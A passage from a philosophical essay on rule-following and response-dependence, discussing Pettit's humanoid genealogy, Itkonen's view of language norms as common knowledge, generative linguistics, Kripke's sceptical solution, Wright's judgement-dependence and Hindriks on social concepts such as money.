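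Names for kinds would make such planning much easier. Pettit leaves open whether the names would come after joint action or develop along with it, and whether creatures might need signs before they could attend to kinds at all. He thinks other animals already have the necessary abilities. Vervet monkeys in Kenya give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and those who hear a call react as if they had seen the animal, though the callers may not intend to inform anyone. Chimpanzees can communicate on purpose. In one experiment, a chimpanzee that needed a stick reached hopelessly towards another in the next enclosure, and the second chimpanzee generally understood and handed it over. Pettit told the physicist Sean Carroll in an interview that a simple language would combine the two abilities, using signs like the vervets' calls with an intention to communicate like the chimpanzee's.

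Suppose the humanoids use the word "tigroo" for a certain kind of animal. Unlike the pigeon's "troor", it names a kind that the speaker is aware of, and those who hear it take the speaker to believe that a tigroo is there. Two humanoids out hunting see the same animal in the long grass. One calls "tigroo" and gets ready to chase it. The other says nothing and stays put.

They may well be puzzled, but Pettit argues that nothing in their lives so far would make either of them think that somebody had made a mistake. Each knows the kind only as the one he or she is sensitized to. They had assumed they had the same kind in mind, and that assumption worked well enough on other days. Now they can drop it and call off the hunt.

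Pettit doubts, for two reasons, that each of them is following even a private rule of saying "tigroo" only when a tigroo is present. A humanoid might intend on each occasion to tell others about the animal in front of her without having any general intention to keep the word for tigroos. And if she did have that intention, she could not fail to carry it out, just as a child could not misapply "blue" if her rule were simply to follow her inclination. "My say-so would be a be-so", Pettit writes in *Lecture 2. Minds that speak control their thought by reasoning*, his notes for a lecture that presented an earlier version of the genealogy.

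The evidence about children does not fit this stage perfectly. Pettit shows that children attend to kinds of activity by mentioning that they protest when a partner doesn't play a game properly, for instance by failing to roll the ball back. A child who protests seems to think already that the partner has done something wrong. Pettit could answer that the child is objecting to the partner's failure to do their part in the game, not to a different idea of what the game is. That reply seems fair, but real children may find it hard to distinguish the two. If so, correction may come with joint action much earlier than in the thought experiment.

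### Teaching and the discovery of error

Finally, Pettit adds teaching, by which he means a joint activity in which teacher and learner both aim for the learner to acquire a skill or a piece of knowledge, such as how to make a tool or which plants are safe to eat. He draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who thinks that our ancestors had full apprenticeships in toolmaking and foraging a few hundred thousand years ago. Sterelny traces a simpler form back a couple of million years to *Homo erectus*, whose young could learn by playing with the tools, half-made tools and raw materials that adults left within reach.

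Suppose the two hunters grew up in a community like this, where experienced trackers taught them both to recognise tigroos. If a teacher took a learner's mistakes to show that she had discovered a slightly different kind of her own, he would have nothing to teach her. Teachers and learners therefore have to treat the kind as a common one, which Pettit calls a "pattern-for-us", and treat anyone with enough training as generally able to recognise it. If the two hunters disagree about the animal in the grass, they can no longer ignore the disagreement without giving up one of those assumptions. They will conclude that one of them has missed a tigroo or mistaken something else for one.

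Since both have had the training, something must have got in the way, and they can look for it as Anna and Ben did. Perhaps the grass hid the animal's markings from one of them. Each hunter is now aiming at the kind of animal that shows up when nothing is restricting or distorting their view, rather than at whatever strikes them as a tigroo. They can fail to recognise that kind of animal, and they know they can, so on Pettit's account they are following a rule.

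It is often unclear which hunter is in the worse position to judge. The hunters would naturally ask other people and suspect whoever is in a small minority. Pettit gives majorities a large practical role here, but he treats their verdict as *evidence* of whether the animal is a tigroo, not as what makes it one. Similarly, if nine thermometers in a room read 20 degrees and a tenth reads 35, we suspect the tenth, but replacing the nine with faulty ones that also read 35 would not warm the room.

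Pettit adds that once the humanoids have settled enough disputes in this way, they will learn what tends to mislead them and have words for it. They can then discount a judgement because someone made it from too far away, without checking how many others agree with it. A hunter who saw the animal close up might reasonably hold out against several who saw it from across a valley. Likewise, a colour-blind person who learns of the condition from others can accept that a thing has a definite colour which they can make out only vaguely, rather than suppose that it has one colour for them and another for everybody else.

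Pettit says that none of this requires much reasoning from the humanoids, who are only just learning to follow rules. They need not put any of these assumptions into words, as long as they are disposed to act as if the assumptions were true, by balking at a disagreement, looking again and checking with someone else.

Pettit compares the humanoids' grasp of a rule to the way a group of friends might know a route across a mountain park. None of them can draw or describe the route, but at each landmark they generally sense which way to go next, and when one of them goes the wrong way the others call him back. They can set out to follow the route, knowing that they might get lost. In the same way, the humanoids have the rule for "tigroo" in view by relying on where their trained inclinations would lead, subject to correction. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the humanoids' position look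 slightly better than it is. The friends will find out at the end whether they have reached the right place, while the humanoids can check their judgements only against further judgements, their own and other people's.

Pettit moves from humanoids to human beings by asking what our following of basic rules consists in, if not a practice like theirs. The question challenges his critics to give another account, but the genealogy shows at most that sensitization, joint action and teaching would together be enough for rule-following, and a creature might come to follow rules in some other way.

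### From *When Minds Speak* to *When Minds Converse*

Pettit developed these ideas in his 2019 Locke Lectures at Oxford. He announced a book based on them as *When Minds Speak* and published it as *When Minds Converse* (2025). His main claim is that our minds are special because we can speak, rather than the other way round. He again uses humanoids, who this time acquire a simple language, and argues that conversation would lead them to develop six capacities, including judgement, reasoning and the ability to hold one another to shared values.

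The lectures treat rule-following as part of reasoning. In his notes, Pettit contrasts reasoning with what he calls "robotic rationality". An agent that believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, may come to believe *q* by reflex, without any belief about how these are connected. A person who reasons also sees that *q* follows. Pettit illustrates the difference with the riddle "Brothers and sisters I have none, but that man's father is my father's son". The answer might simply occur to someone, but a person who reasons it out sees why it is right, because "my father's son" can only be the speaker and so the man must be the speaker's son.

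Reasoning of this sort follows a rule, and eventually a basic one. Someone who judges that a figure is a rectangle can explain why by mentioning its four straight lines and the angles between them, but may have nothing more to say when judging that several figures are regular in shape. Pettit then introduces a three-stage story like the later one, but with a simpler middle stage in which people just assume that the examples show all of them the same property. He doesn't mention joint action there.

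The lecture notes mention a robot as an example of an agent that is rational by reflex. But artificial intelligence does not come up in the notes, the published abstracts of the lectures, the interview with Carroll or Cathal O'Madagain's review of the book.

It is less clear how far Pettit thinks other people are *necessary*. In the abstracts in *Minds that Speak* (Pettit 2019), he allows that creatures without speech might be able to judge and reason, although speech ensures that its users can. In the lecture notes, he suggests, with a question mark, that people can reason only if they are open to checking their judgements against one another's.

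O'Madagain (2026), in *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, describes experiments in which he and his colleagues gave young children two pieces of evidence about where a marble was. When the second contradicted the first, three-year-olds went by whatever they had seen last, without looking for more evidence before choosing. In another version, a child saw one piece of evidence and then watched a partner choose the opposite place. Children were significantly more likely to check again in this version, as one would expect if disagreement with others first teaches people to question their own judgement.

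Great apes reliably looked again when their own evidence conflicted, more often than the three-year-olds did, but largely ignored a partner who chose differently. O'Madagain concludes that creatures may come to care about evidence in this way on their own as well as through others. This makes it harder to dismiss the possibility, which Pettit considers conceivable but unlikely, that a creature might learn on its own to discount some of its responses. But the apes were checking where one reward was, and they could do that without having a general kind in mind or trying to apply it correctly, both of which Pettit requires for rule-following.

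## Itkonen's account: the rules of a language as common knowledge

The Finnish linguist Esa Itkonen denies that a person could come to follow a rule alone, a possibility Pettit leaves open. For Itkonen, people's knowledge of one another is part of what a rule of language is. Since *Grammatical Theory and Metascience* (1978), he has argued that a language is a system of social norms, which determine what its speakers ought to say and how others ought to understand it. In *The Social Ontology of Linguistic Meaning* (1997), he identified this view with the response-dependence of Johnston and Pettit. He cites Pettit's version as *response-authorization*, a name that emphasizes the authority of people's responses over correct use.

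### Why memory cannot check itself

Wittgenstein argued that nobody could have a private language, one that refers to a person's own experiences and whose rules only that person knows. Itkonen's *The Central Role of Normativity in Language and in Linguistics* (2008) gives a simple version of this argument, in which it hardly matters what the private words refer to.

Suppose a woman has invented a word and is about to use it. To know what it means, she has to remember how she decided to use it, or how she used it before. If she wonders whether she remembers correctly, she can only consult the same memory again. Wittgenstein compared this to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. So whatever seems right to her will be right. But people follow a rule only if there is a difference between a right and a wrong way of applying it, a test that Itkonen takes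 from the philosopher Peter Winch. Itkonen concludes that she is not following a rule.

She might try keeping a record. She decides to call blue things "mlue", paints a blue patch on paper and writes "mlue" under it. Itkonen replies that she could later interpret this picture in any number of ways, for example as a warning *not* to say "mlue" when she sees something blue, or as a reminder to find out whether any language has that word for blue. If she adds an explanation in other private words, she has to remember what those mean too, and so on without end. If she writes the explanation in English, she is relying on a public language. Even then she might be colour-blind without knowing it, or have forgotten so much English that she thinks the note tells her to wash her teeth. Other people can also be wrong, and Itkonen admits that perhaps everyone is insane. But he thinks only other people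 make a genuine check possible.

This argument has a gap, because being unable to discover a mistake is different from being unable to make one. Itkonen's own examples suggest that the woman can make one. If she misreads her note, she gets her rule wrong, so she must have a rule. To close the gap, he would need to assume that a mistake nobody could detect is not a mistake, which many philosophers deny. It is also unclear why other people's memories should help if her own can't, since she has to remember what *their* words mean when they tell her that she has used a word wrongly.

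The argument also does not answer Kripke's sceptic, who grants everyone a perfect memory and asks what fact about meaning there was to remember. The picture of the blue patch raises the sceptic's problem because it fits many rules, and it would fit just as many if a whole community had painted it.

### Three levels of knowledge

To explain what makes a rule social, Itkonen also argues that social things, unlike physical things, exist if and only if people have common knowledge that they exist. There were thunderstorms long before anyone had the concept of a thunderstorm. But people could not have given and obeyed commands before they could recognise a command, and coins would be only pieces of metal if people no longer knew that they were money.

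He adapts his definition of *common knowledge* from David Lewis. A group has common knowledge of X if the following are true of practically any two members, A and B:

1. A knows X.
2. A knows that B knows X.
3. A knows that B knows that A knows X.

Itkonen illustrates common knowledge with a customer cashing a cheque at a bank. The customer knows what to do, and knows that the teller knows it too. He also knows that the teller knows that he knows, which is why he doesn't announce at the counter that he needs no instructions. In theory the levels go on for ever, but Itkonen says that in practice people seldom go beyond the third or fourth, and nobody can manage ten.

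Suppose it later turns out that the teller was having an attack of insanity and knew nothing about what the customer knew. Itkonen thinks this does not invalidate the customer's attitude, because in those surroundings he was *entitled to expect* the teller to know his business. So common knowledge is partly normative. It is an idealised model of how members of an institution may rely on one another, rather than a description of everyone's mental state at each moment. Itkonen criticises Lewis for overlooking this.

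The amendment deals with the insane teller, but it changes the usual meaning of "knows", since nobody can know that the teller knows something if he doesn't. The definition also uses one norm, about what people are entitled to expect, to explain what norms are. That would be a serious fault if Itkonen were trying to build norms out of something else, but he isn't, because he agrees with Hume that one cannot derive what people ought to do from what they do. His account describes how people who already recognise norms share rules. It does not answer Kripke's sceptic, who asks what makes the rule they share addition and not quaddition.

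The definition answers a question from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who had asked how a word's public meaning differs from an idea that each person has, given that the meaning must enter people's minds to pass from one generation to the next. Itkonen answers that a language consists only of what individuals know, but that their knowledge has to fit together in the right pattern. He compares it to a fishing net, which consists only of lines but can catch fish that a single line cannot.

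### From common knowledge to response-dependence

Itkonen applies this definition to a sentence that the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous in the 1960s:

"John is easy to please" is a correct sentence if and only if it is commonly known to be a correct sentence.

The weather is different, since it can rain on an empty island without anyone knowing. When it rains in a town, the rain also explains how people know about it. According to Itkonen, our knowledge of the sentence has no such simple explanation. It rests on general facts about how people learn a language, and he thinks nobody could give a really satisfactory answer if asked why the sentence is correct.

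English has infinitely many correct sentences, and nobody has considered most of them. Itkonen therefore says that common knowledge is primarily knowledge of norms, such as those for combining words, and that people extend it to new sentences by analogy. This serves as his answer to Kripke's extension condition, but it leaves the hardest part open, because a new sentence resembles old ones in many ways. "John is easy to please" has the same surface structure as "John is eager to please", but John is the one being pleased in the first and the one pleasing others in the second. The problem of the finite examples therefore remains, because something has to settle which resemblances count.

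Itkonen then moves from sentences to social facts in general. We can usually understand a statement without knowing whether it is true. We know what it would take for there to be a coin under the floorboards, for example, even if we have never looked. Itkonen thinks that social facts are different, and that nobody could know what would make "John is easy to please" correct without also knowing that it *is* correct. So for any statement X about a social fact, he proposes:

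X is true if and only if X is commonly known to be true.

He compares this with the general formula for response-dependence, which links whether something is an instance of a concept to whether people identify it as one under favourable circumstances. Itkonen writes that the "basic identity" between the two formulas is "obvious at once", but the difference between knowing and identifying matters. Nobody can know that a sentence is correct unless it is correct, so half of Itkonen's equivalence is trivial. The substantial half is that no sentence is correct without people knowing it. People can identify a coat as black when it is blue, as Anna did under the street lamp, so the response-dependence formula needs its clause about favourable conditions. Itkonen's formula has no such clause and does not need one as long as it uses the word "known". If he replaced "known" with "judged", he would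 have to specify whose judgements count and when.

Itkonen also points out that defenders of response-dependence consider their formula a priori, as he considers the norms of language. But these are different kinds of statement. Pettit takes it to be a priori that blue things look blue in favourable conditions, but not that any particular coat is blue, whereas Itkonen thinks speakers are certain of the particular norms of their language. His view is closer to the connection Bowell makes in *Wittgenstein, Grammar and Response-Dependence* between response-dependence and Wittgenstein's "hinge propositions", which people hold fast while they question other things.

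### Rule-sentences and ravens

A *rule-sentence* is Itkonen's term for a statement that describes a rule. His favourite example is "In English, the definite article precedes the noun". No utterance can falsify this sentence, whereas a single white raven would falsify the similar-looking generalisation "All ravens are black". If somebody says "Man the came in", we conclude that they have spoken incorrectly, not that the rule-sentence is false, and "The man came in" is consistent with it. Itkonen made the same point about poker in 1978, in a passage that he reprints in *Concerning the Synthesis between Intuition-based Study of Norms and Observation-based Study* (2005). A full house beats a flush even if the player with the flush takes the pot in some particular game.

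The linguist Fred Karlsson objected that incorrect sentences are no different from albino ravens, since in both cases we can set aside an abnormal specimen. Itkonen replied that the hypothesis is about *all* ravens, so an albino does falsify it, although it would not falsify a hypothesis about prototypical ravens. That is true, but Karlsson could adopt the second hypothesis, and then albinos would not count against it, just as slips of the tongue do not count against the rule about articles. A better reason to distinguish the two is that someone who says "man the" has made a mistake and can correct it, whereas an albino raven has made no mistake.

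Other linguists deny that grammatical correctness exists. Geoffrey Sampson and Anna Babarczy have called it an illusion and an invention of present-day linguistics. In a review of *Normativity in Language and Linguistics*, which Itkonen co-edited, Torre (2021) reports Michael Kac's reply that a rule can have exceptions without being false, and that linguists have distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences throughout the history of their subject.

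The rule about articles has exceptions, such as "Ivan the Terrible". Itkonen answers that anyone who knows English understands which norm he means and disregards such cases without a list of them. He could just as well have said that "the man" is right and "man the" is wrong, and left his audience to recognise the norm. This closely resembles Pettit's idea that a few examples can exemplify one rule for a person even though they fit many rules. Itkonen wrote in 1983 that a computer could not do the same, because someone would first have to tell it all the exceptions. Language models now learn such patterns from text without any list of exceptions.

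On Itkonen's account, speakers know these rules with certainty, but linguists still have something to discover. His example is Panini, who wrote a grammar of Sanskrit in about 400 BC. Panini's contemporaries knew the same simple facts about Sanskrit as he did, but only he could organise them into a system. Such a system is a theory and may be wrong, even when nobody doubts the facts it covers. Speakers are also certain only about clear cases. When usage varies, or a sentence is unusual or complicated, Itkonen agrees that linguists have to observe what people say.

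### Norms and percentages

Observation can also show how far people depart from a norm. English speakers often drop a t or d at the end of a word. Itkonen, referring to work by the linguist Richard Hudson, says that speakers typically keep the final t sound about 50% of the time in "mist", 65% in "left" and 80% in "missed". Yet the norm is that all three words end in a t sound. Somebody who drops the t in "mist" half the time is not following a rule to drop it half the time. Itkonen thinks that a full account of English needs both the norm and the percentages, and that it would be wrong to reduce the norm to the percentages.

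But norms change. Itkonen says that once people follow a norm less than half the time, if not sooner, it has begun to lose its force and will eventually disappear. He suggests that in a hundred years the correct way to pronounce "mist" may be like "miss". It took about 300 years, from 1450 to 1750, for "Did he see the dragon?" to replace "Saw he the dragon?".

The 50% threshold does not fit Itkonen's account very well. If a norm exists as long as people have common knowledge of it, its existence depends on which pronunciation they consider correct. They might hardly ever pronounce the t in "mist" and still agree that careful speakers should. On his view, declining use should be a common cause of a norm's disappearance, but the norm is gone only when people stop recognising it.

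### Haukioja on grammaticality

Jussi Haukioja, a philosopher at Itkonen's university in Turku, used response-dependence to explain what it is for a sentence to be grammatical. In *Grammaticality, response-dependence and the ontology of linguistic objects*, Haukioja (2000) treats a native speaker's knowledge of a language as an instance of the rule-following problem. He argues that we acquire the concept of a grammatical sentence from examples, much as Pettit says we acquire the concept of blue. He concludes that grammaticality is an abstract property that is objective but tied to the responses of competent speakers.

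A well-known sentence from psycholinguistics illustrates how it could be both. Most people who read "The horse raced past the barn fell" at first think it is ungrammatical, because they take "raced" as the main verb. Many change their minds when someone explains that the sentence is about a horse that a rider raced past the barn. If grammaticality were simply what speakers say when asked, the explanation would have made the sentence grammatical. It is more natural to say that the sentence was grammatical all along and that something had hindered their judgement. On this view, speakers' responses still determine what is grammatical, but only those given in favourable conditions.

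Linguists need some distinction of this kind in their experiments too. Hubert Haider points out that when they claim to have measured grammaticality, they have really measured acceptability, which is only indirect evidence of grammaticality. He says it is virtually impossible to get informants to agree completely, even about a set of grammatical sentences. This seems to conflict with Itkonen's claim that speakers hardly differ over clear cases. Itkonen can reply that he already idealises by setting aside, for example, mistakes due to drunkenness, private jokes and sentences that need an unusual context. These are in effect unfavourable conditions, although his equivalence does not mention them.

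### How Itkonen differs from Pettit

In 1978 Itkonen wrote that human beings make all their concepts but not the physical things that fall under them, and he later cited Pettit for the same view. Neither thinks, for example, that people make things blue. Both also believe that thought is social but that we should explain people's actions by their individual beliefs and goals. Pettit had suggested that this combination was somehow unique, and Itkonen answered that his own 1983 book already contained it.

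Itkonen and Pettit differ over how closely the facts are tied to what people know. Itkonen holds that social facts exist exactly when they are known. Pettit allows the facts to differ from what people believe, because an unnoticed hindrance may mislead a whole generation. Pettit also treats the verdict of a majority mainly as evidence, whereas Itkonen thinks there would be no rule of language at all without the knowledge that its speakers share.

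This disagreement is narrower than it looks, because whether "blue" is the English word for a certain colour is a separate question from whether a particular coat is blue. Itkonen's equivalence is plausible for the first question, since it would be very odd if "blue" were really the word for yellow and no speaker of English had ever known. Pettit need not disagree, because he accepts that a majority cannot be wrong about an arbitrary convention. Pettit's gap matters for the second question, and Itkonen also thinks that physical facts can exist without anyone knowing them.

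The two accounts are harder to reconcile over sentences that nobody has yet considered. On Haukioja's approach, such a sentence can be grammatical because competent speakers *would* accept it in favourable conditions, although nobody knows this yet and their first reaction might be wrong. Itkonen has to say that people already know the sentence is correct because it follows by analogy from norms they know. That seems too loose a use of "know", particularly for a sentence like the one about the horse, which most people reject when they first see it. If he admits that they don't know, then some sentences are correct without anyone knowing it, and his account has the same kind of gap as Pettit's.

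### The generative linguists' objection

The best-known opposition to Itkonen comes from *generative linguistics*, the tradition Chomsky founded, which treats a grammar as a mental structure. The linguistics blog *Faculty of Language* (2016) describes grammars as mental objects in the brains of native speakers that underlie their ability to produce and understand a practically unlimited number of sentences. Chomsky described the standpoint of generative grammar as "that of individual psychology" (quoted in Itkonen's *An Assessment of (Mentalist) Cognitive Semantics*, 2016). On this view, linguists study the language in each person's head, and its rules are mostly unconscious.

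The philosopher Peter Ludlow accepts that a person can be right or wrong about some "surfacey" rules, such as the rule that "snow" refers to snow, and might defer to the community about them. But he says linguists are usually interested in another kind of rule, such as subjacency, which limits how far a question word can move from the place where we interpret it. English speakers reject "What did you hear the rumour that Mary bought?", but only people who have studied linguistics know the rule it breaks. Speakers can hardly have common knowledge of a rule that most of them don't know.

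Accepting this objection is compatible with response-dependence. Miščević (2018), in *Intuitions*, holds that a string of sounds is a correct sentence because a normal speaker would produce and accept it, but that the speaker's inner linguistic competence determines those responses. People who hear "Mary knows that Jane loves herself" take it to mean that Jane loves Jane, though few could explain why it can't mean that Jane loves Mary. Miščević says that if a speaker's competence had systematically led him to hear it the other way, the sentence would have had a different structure. On his view, a linguist therefore needs to know only what an individual speaker would say and mean, and can leave the question of whether that speaker's English is good to sociology.

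Miščević finds it harder to leave out the community when he discusses word meaning. He imagines someone who believes that "promiscuous" is a posh word for "promising" and announces that he likes promiscuous candidates. The speaker has used the right word according to his own competence. But Miščević accepts, as Itkonen would expect, that the sentence has an embarrassing public meaning because of how most people would understand it.

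Itkonen's first reply to the generative linguists is that an unconscious mental structure is not a rule that anyone follows, because people are, or can become, conscious of the rules they follow or break. If we call any inner structure a private language, Itkonen says, we might as well say that atoms have private languages.

He also distinguishes a language from the psychology of its speakers. A grammarian can describe a language without describing how speakers' minds work, just as an astronomer with a telescope describes the moon and not her own eyesight. According to the generative linguist Paul Kiparsky, Panini's grammar did not aim at psychological accuracy, yet he considers it the most complete generative grammar ever written. Chomsky's early theory used "transformations", which turn one sentence structure into another. If speakers really performed these operations, sentences that involved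 more of them should take longer to produce or understand. Jerry Fodor and his colleagues concluded in 1974 that the experimental results went against this. Itkonen thinks transformations may still be a good way to state what is correct in a language.

Finally, he argues that generative linguists rely in practice on the norms that their theory leaves out. Chomsky could use "John is easy to please" as an example because he knew that everybody knew it was correct. The generative linguist Ray Jackendoff wrote that "Amy nine ate peanuts" is not a possible sentence of English. Itkonen answers that it must be possible, since Jackendoff wrote it, but that it is *incorrect*. In *Hermeneutics and generative linguistics* (2019) he describes this as a tension between the movement's official view, modelled on the natural sciences, and its strong affinities with the human sciences.

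The comparison with atoms is hasty. Generative linguists can say that they are looking for whatever mechanism explains speakers' judgements, without claiming that people follow unconscious rules the way they follow the rules of poker. Itkonen can accept such a mechanism, since he distinguishes social norms from the way individuals internalise them. An abstract for the workshop *Exploring normativity in language and linguistics* makes the same distinction, describing norms as social and speakers' internalisations of them as mental.

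Subjacency remains difficult for both sides. Itkonen can say that speakers know the sentence about the rumour is wrong, and that subjacency is only a linguist's theory about why. But many people reject such sentences the first time they meet one, although nobody has taught them a norm against it. Similar mental mechanisms would explain why they agree, but not why they are *right*. A mechanism can go wrong, as it does when readers reject the sentence about the horse, and we cannot tell just from a description of how it works which of its results are mistakes. Kripke raised this difficulty for dispositions, and it arises for unconscious mechanisms too.

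## Whose response counts: the speaker, the community or an official

Itkonen ties the rules of a language to what its speakers all know, and Pettit ties basic rules to how competent people respond when nothing hinders them. Other philosophers think the response that counts comes from the community that judges a speaker, from the speaker herself, or from an official such as a referee.

A football example helps compare them. Suppose a team scores when the whole ball crosses the goal line, and the referee has no video to consult. A shot hits the crossbar, bounces down near the line and spins out. The attackers celebrate, the defenders protest, and most of the crowd shouts that the ball never went in. The referee, who was standing behind a defender, gives a goal. A photograph from beside the post later shows that part of the ball was still on the line.

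### Kripke's sceptical solution

Kripke's sceptic argued that no fact about you makes it true that you meant addition. A *straight* solution would identify such a fact. In a *sceptical* solution, which Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, one concedes that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic demands and tries to show that we may still talk about meaning. Kripke compares this to David Hume's treatment of causation. Hume found no necessary connection between events but explained why people speak as if there were one.

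Boghossian divides Kripke's solution into two parts. The first gives up the idea that a sentence gets its meaning from the conditions that would make it true, and looks instead at its *assertibility conditions*, the circumstances in which people are entitled to assert it, and at the use that asserting it has in their lives. The second describes these conditions for sentences like "Jones means addition by 'plus'". People may say this of Jones if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy sums, and if his mistakes are not bizarre. If he answers 28 to 19 + 19, they can see that he forgot to carry, but if he answered 5 to 68 + 57, they could not see it as an attempt to add. These judgements are useful because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as they do.

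Kripke appeals to the community to explain how a speaker can be mistaken. If we consider Jones by himself, we can record that he is inclined to say 125, but nothing entitles us to say he should have said something else. Once we compare his answers with other people's, we can correct him. Kripke concludes nobody *considered in isolation* can count as meaning anything. A castaway may still count as adding if we compare his sums with our own.

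On Kripke's account, agreement matters only to when people may say that Jones means addition. He explicitly rejected the theory that the right answer to a sum is whatever most people say. The sum of 68 and 57 is 125 whatever anybody answers, and the sceptic never disputed the arithmetic. If Kripke had claimed that meaning addition *consists in* agreeing with the majority, he would have been offering a straight solution, a dispositional theory applied to a whole community instead of one person. Under that theory, the whole community could never be wrong, which Boghossian considers implausible.

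So the crowd at the match cannot settle whether the ball went into the goal by outnumbering the referee. The sceptical solution instead concerns whether the players and spectators are entitled to say that she means by "goal" what they mean. They are still entitled to say so after one bad call, because they can see how she went wrong. They would lose that entitlement if she began giving goals for shots that hit the corner flag and insisted that she was going on as before.

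Boghossian doubts that the solution supports Kripke's conclusion about isolated people. Kripke says he is only describing when people in fact make assertions about what someone means. A description of our practice could show that *our* language involves a community, but not that every possible language must. Boghossian also points out, following Warren Goldfarb, that we seem able to say that Jones means addition on a condition that mentions nobody else, namely that he has answered most problems so far with their sum. Kripke can hardly object that we are taking the meaning of "sum" for granted, since he uses ordinary words freely in describing the practice.

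A more serious difficulty is that assertibility conditions are themselves conditions of correct use. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with the sentence "Let's write a fugue!", which expresses a plan and does not state a fact. A speaker might use it correctly if he plans to write a fugue, or if he plans to write a fugue before a certain date or a novel after it. If the sceptic is right, no fact about the speaker or his community decides between these conditions, and the same goes for "Jones means addition". The solution therefore seems to need the kind of facts it gave up. Wright (1984) saw promise in the idea that a community can support a "thinner" notion of correctness, but agreed that a community does no better than a private speaker at supporting fully objective meaning.

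George Wilson has proposed a reading that may escape this charge. On his view, the sceptic refutes only the idea that a speaker first singles out a property and then pairs a word with it, so there can still be facts about meaning, which people settle over time as they use their words. Critics reply that the sceptic can challenge these facts too, since the uses that are supposed to settle a meaning are always finite.

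### Wright on what a person intends

Crispin Wright gives the speaker authority, but only over what she intends. He starts from a puzzle about self-knowledge. Wittgenstein's teacher can say at once that he meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000, although he never thought about that step. He needs no evidence about himself to know this, just as he needs none to know that he has a headache. But unlike a headache, intending has no special feeling from which he could learn the answer. Intentions, like honesty and courage, also have to fit what the person goes on to do, and people are often poor judges of their own honesty. Wright proposes that the teacher's best opinion about what he intended partly determines what he intended, rather than detecting an intention that was already complete in every detail.

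Wright calls facts of this kind *judgement-dependent*. The contrast he has in mind comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. To find out which way round things are for a given concept, Wright begins with what he calls a *provisional equation*. For red it is:

If conditions C hold, then x is red if and only if S judges that x is red.

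The provisional equation puts the conditions first because of a chameleon example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains. Suppose a red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. Someone turns on the light to judge its colour, and the chameleon changes to green. If being red were a matter of what people would judge in good light, the chameleon would not have been red in the dark. The provisional equation avoids this mistake, but only by leaving open what colour things are when conditions C do not hold.

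The equation has to meet four requirements before Wright will say that judgements determine the facts:

1. Anyone who has the concept can know the equation *a priori*.
2. The conditions are *substantial*. They might specify an attentive observer with normal sight, out of doors at noon on a cloudy summer's day, but they cannot be "whatever it takes to get it right".
3. The conditions are *independent*, in that they do not presuppose any facts about which things are red.
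4. Nothing else explains why the equation meets the first three requirements. Wright calls this the *extremal* condition.

According to Wright, colour passes this test and shape does not. To judge the shape of a solid object, a person must look at it from several sides while it keeps its shape, so the conditions for judging shape presuppose facts about shape. Several people could avoid this by looking from different sides at once, but measurements would still take precedence over their judgements where they conflicted, and only experience can show that looks and measurements agree. The fourth requirement deals with cases like pain. It may be a priori that people who have the concept are in pain exactly when they judge that they are, but the explanation may be that nobody can overlook or mistake their own pain.

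For intention, the equation would be roughly this:

If Jones is attentive, grasps the concept of intention and is not deceiving himself, then he intends to do something if and only if he believes he intends to do it.

The clause about self-deception causes trouble because it looks like a disguised way of saying "whatever it takes". According to the lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), Wright deletes the clause and makes a weaker claim. Without the clause, the equation is false of some people, since self-deception happens. But Wright thinks we are entitled to accept the equation in any particular case without evidence, unless we have some reason not to. His reason is that people's opinions about their intentions help to determine those intentions. Jones can still be wrong about what he intends if what he does conflicts badly enough with what he says.

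The referee's own view of whether she meant to signal a goal or a free kick, and of which rule she was trying to apply, counts for far more than the crowd's. If she sincerely says she thought it was enough for most of the ball to cross the line, that is good reason to believe she was following that rule. But what she says has no bearing on which rule governs the match or where the ball was.

Boghossian objected in 1989 that judgement-dependence cannot be right about mental content in general. Whether a hat is chic may well depend on what people judge, because we can say what those judgements are without first settling which hats are chic. But the teacher's opinion that he meant 1002 is itself a mental state with a content. The equation presupposes that content, which violates the independence requirement. If the opinion got its content from a further opinion about it, that one would need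 a content too, and so on without end.

In *Replies Part II* (2012), Wright accepts that this is a problem and says that it moved him towards a different version. He borrows Donald Davidson's idea that the facts about a person's mind are whatever an ideal interpreter with all the relevant information would say they are. Wright also requires the interpreter to contradict people's own accounts of themselves as little as possible, and to ascribe to them as few states as possible that they would not acknowledge. A person's opinions about herself then still help to determine her intentions, but the interpreter makes sense of all her words and actions together, so no single opinion needs to have its content before the rest. Wright admits in a footnote that this may not fully remove the worry, since it seems to make a person's states depend on the imagined interpreter's attitudes.

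He also describes the *Default View*, which he considers closer to Wittgenstein. On this view, people's sincere statements about their own minds have authority because the rules of our talk about minds give it to them, and looking for a deeper explanation is a mistake. This avoids the regress, but because it relies on rules, it cannot explain what following a rule is.

Boghossian's objection does less damage to the narrower claim that a person's opinions help to fix her intentions. Someone who takes the contents of judgements for granted, as Pettit does, could still hold this. But it would not answer Kripke's sceptic, who would ask what makes the teacher's opinion an opinion about adding two. Miller, in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention* (2009), argues that Wright's defence of the narrower claim would make shape judgement-dependent too, and so would destroy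 the contrast with colour that Wright's test relies on. Richard Holton, in *Intention detecting* (1994), tries to make sense of Wright's claim but denies that it implies we do not detect our intentions.

### Hindriks on money, goals and other statuses

A ruby that nobody has ever seen can be red, because what matters is how it *would* look. A shell that nobody has ever accepted as money is not money. Frank Hindriks (2006), in *Acceptance-dependence*, concludes that many social concepts depend on the *actual* responses of groups, and not on how an ideal observer would respond. He distinguishes a direct form of this dependence, a form that involves an authority, and an indirect form that involves a rule:

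x is F in a context if and only if the group there accepts x as F.

x is F in a context if and only if an authority there declares that x is F.

x is F in a context if and only if the group there accepts a rule, or an authority has declared one to be in force, and x is F according to that rule.

In a society without a government, shells can be money because people accept them as money. Where there is a central bank, people in effect delegate their acceptance to it, and its declarations determine what is money. One person can be wrong about whether shells are money by misjudging what others accept, but the community as a whole cannot be wrong if its members are right about one another's attitudes. By contrast, everybody might be wrong about the colour of a coat if they saw it under a sodium lamp. People can also change what counts as money by persuading enough others to stop accepting shells,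 but they cannot change a coat's colour by persuasion.

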